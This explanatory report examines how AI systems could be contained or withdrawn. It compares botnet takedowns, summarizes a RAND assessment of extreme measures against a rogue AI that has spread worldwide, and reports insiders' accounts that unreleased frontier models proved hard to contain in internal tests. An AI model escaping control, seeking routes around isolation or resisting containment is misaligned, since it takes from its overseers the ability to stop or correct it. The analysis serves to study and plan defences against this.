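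The operation isolated the infected machines but left the software on each one until its owner removed it. Nobody was arrested. CrowdStrike says the network is irrecoverable, while Martin points out that the operator might try to build another, and both could be true, as they were of Emotet.

A network's methods can also remain in use after it is disrupted. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, including one called Kimwolf. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets* lists 20 companies and other organisations that helped, as well as Dutch police and Europol. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that several other botnets had by then copied the way Kimwolf spread.

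### What botnets lack

In all these cases, people did the planning and adapting. Criminals rewrote Conficker after the defenders' mistakes, and Emotet's gang arranged its return. The software on an infected computer could follow instructions and copy itself, but it could not work out why the instructions had stopped or invent another way to get them. An isolated Sality machine therefore did nothing new. An isolated AI agent might keep working on its last task or look for other agents by a route that nobody had blocked.

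Defenders also benefit from the hardware that the most capable AI models need. A botnet's program is tiny and runs unnoticed on an old home computer, but these models need expensive specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide and which somebody has to pay for. A rogue agent that depended on such a model could not keep running on a forgotten laptop for six years, as Conficker did. This advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

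### RAND's assessment of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do quickly and by itself to counter a rogue AI, a far more extreme case than any botnet. He assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and is an imminent threat to humanity or the US government.

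| Option | Feasibility | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Highly uncertain, and needs conditions that are unlikely to hold together | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Partial or temporary disruption may be possible, but not complete physical disconnection | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other essential services |
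| Releasing AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down | Relatively more likely to work, but speculative | Less direct damage, but the tools might themselves escape control |

The nuclear option would use the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion high above the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take 150 explosions. Even then, ordinary building materials might protect much of the equipment inside data centres. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. The United States would cripple the computers and power supplies that people needed to fight the AI, possibly without harming the AI as much.

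The internet is difficult to shut down because its designers built it to survive the loss of parts. It has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over a thousand sites where networks exchange traffic. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 of these sites, along with important groups of cables, could disrupt most traffic. This agrees with the simulations in which removing a few hubs did far more damage than removing members at random. But private links and satellites would remain, and a capable AI might find routes through them. The shutdown would only slow or isolate the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet themselves.

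One of the two kinds of AI tool would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other, a hunter, would track down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter would have an advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power a little at a time. However, a hunter free enough to defeat the rogue AI might be too free for people to control, and Vermeer suspects that no design could both defeat the rogue AI and stay under human control.

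His conclusion that existing tools are unlikely to work applies to the extreme case he chose. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever people know where the AI is. He also expects countries to have many more options if they agree on a plan beforehand. The advice to plan early is sound, because disrupting Sality took about nine years of police work even though it was not trying to outwit investigators.

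Anyone using such a plan would first have to know what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A central need was to work out who or what was responsible, because that would affect how other countries responded.

### Downloaded models and served models

Whether an AI model can be isolated depends heavily on who has its weights. A developer that has published the weights can take down its download page or change the licence, but it has no list of the copies and no way to delete them remotely.

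In 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers only. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already downloaded copies, and the smallest version fitted on an ordinary memory stick. Unlike the Conficker worm, which spread by itself, a weights file does nothing until someone runs it. Authorities could therefore act against a company that offered a dangerous model to the public, but they could not be sure that no private copies were left.

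A served model stays on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers only send it requests. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, so they are physically distributed too. But each developer can close an account, change the model for everyone or stop serving it without needing thousands of owners to agree. The number of copies matters less here than the number of people who can independently decide to keep one running. If someone stole the weights, the developer could no longer be sure of stopping every copy.

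### OpenClaw and MoltBook

Some agents combine components that can be recalled with others that cannot. OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, turns a language model into an agent that can read its owner's messages, use websites and run other programs. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, but it usually relies on a language model that runs on a company's servers, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's models. In January 2026, OpenClaw agents began joining MoltBook, the social network for AI agents, in large numbers.

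| Component | Who could switch it off | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| MoltBook's website | The site's operator | The agents themselves |
| A served model | The company that serves it | Agents that use a different model |
| OpenClaw | Each owner, on their own computer | Everybody else's copies |
| A downloaded model | Each person who runs it | Everybody else's copies |

Within days of MoltBook's launch, security researchers discovered that its database was open to outsiders, who could have taken over any agent's account. The operator had to take the site offline for repairs and reset the keys that agents used to log in. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, so the network had far fewer decision-makers than its size suggests.

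In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription and began charging separately for that use. This raised the cost for many owners at once, but they could pay the extra or switch to another company's model. Even if all the model suppliers had acted together to cut off OpenClaw, agents running on downloaded models would still have worked.

Neither event tested containment against resistance. The agents had no evident plan to keep MoltBook open, and Li and colleagues found that agents on the site seldom even answered one another's questions. The case does show that an agent on a home computer can still depend on a company that can switch it off.

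### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that the companies' strongest internal models have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Unreleased models should be the easiest kind to isolate, since one company holds all the copies. Mills also reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop.

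Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, because a model that writes a company's software and runs its experiments needs access to the company's systems. The report relies on insiders' accounts, not published test results, so it is better evidence of how worried they are than of exactly what went wrong. It is also not evidence about systems with many components. If a company struggles to contain a single model on its own computers, the difficulty comes from what the model can do, and distribution would be an additional problem.

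### Withdrawing a model that people use

Restoring an earlier AI model can be technically simple. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users complained, some because they preferred the older model's manner and some because they treated it as a companion. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and soon did. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day.

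OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it had kept the weights and had computers ready to run them. The pressure to restore it came entirely from people, and the model did nothing to preserve itself. Although a replacement was available from the first day, OpenAI reversed the withdrawal for a reason unrelated to the model's safety.

The US military's dispute with Anthropic involved much deeper dependence. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but he allowed the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Claude had been the only leading model available on the department's classified networks.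 Closing an account takes minutes, so the six months were for finding substitutes and rebuilding whatever relied on Claude.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, though in August a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The same ability makes a served model easy to restrict. A customer that depends on a model therefore has a reason to want one its supplier cannot switch off.

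Downloaded models meet that demand, but no supplier can withdraw them centrally. In a report described by The Record in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies using Chinese models with downloadable weights would need years to remove them later. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The warning is a forecast, not a record of any removal, and the chairs have a motive to stress the difficulty because they want to restrict such models. But it is plausible, because each company would have to find everywhere it used the models, choose replacements and test its products again.

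### Skills, alternatives and contracts

Reverting can take years partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancer in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the few months after it arrived, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so some other change at the clinics may have caused the drop.

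Organisations also get rid of the alternatives. An airline that dismisses its human planners usually also gives up their office, their training programme and the old software. Maintaining these costs money every year and brings no benefit until something goes wrong, so a competitor that closes them will have lower costs. Saving an old AI model is cheap by comparison, but the copy is useful only if it still works with everything that has changed since.

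Contracts can cause further delay, because a company that has promised customers a service built on a particular model must find a substitute or break the promise. The supply-chain designation also affected defence contractors, which had to keep Claude out of their work for the department although they had no dispute with Anthropic.

A software failure in July 2024 gives an idea of what happens when systems stop and nobody has had time to prepare. CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly.

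Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its rivals. One reason was that its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes, so the airline had aircraft and crews but had trouble matching them. This was an accident with an ordinary program, and everyone involved was trying to restore the same system. An airline that switched off its rostering AI because the AI was dangerous could not end the disruption by switching it back on.
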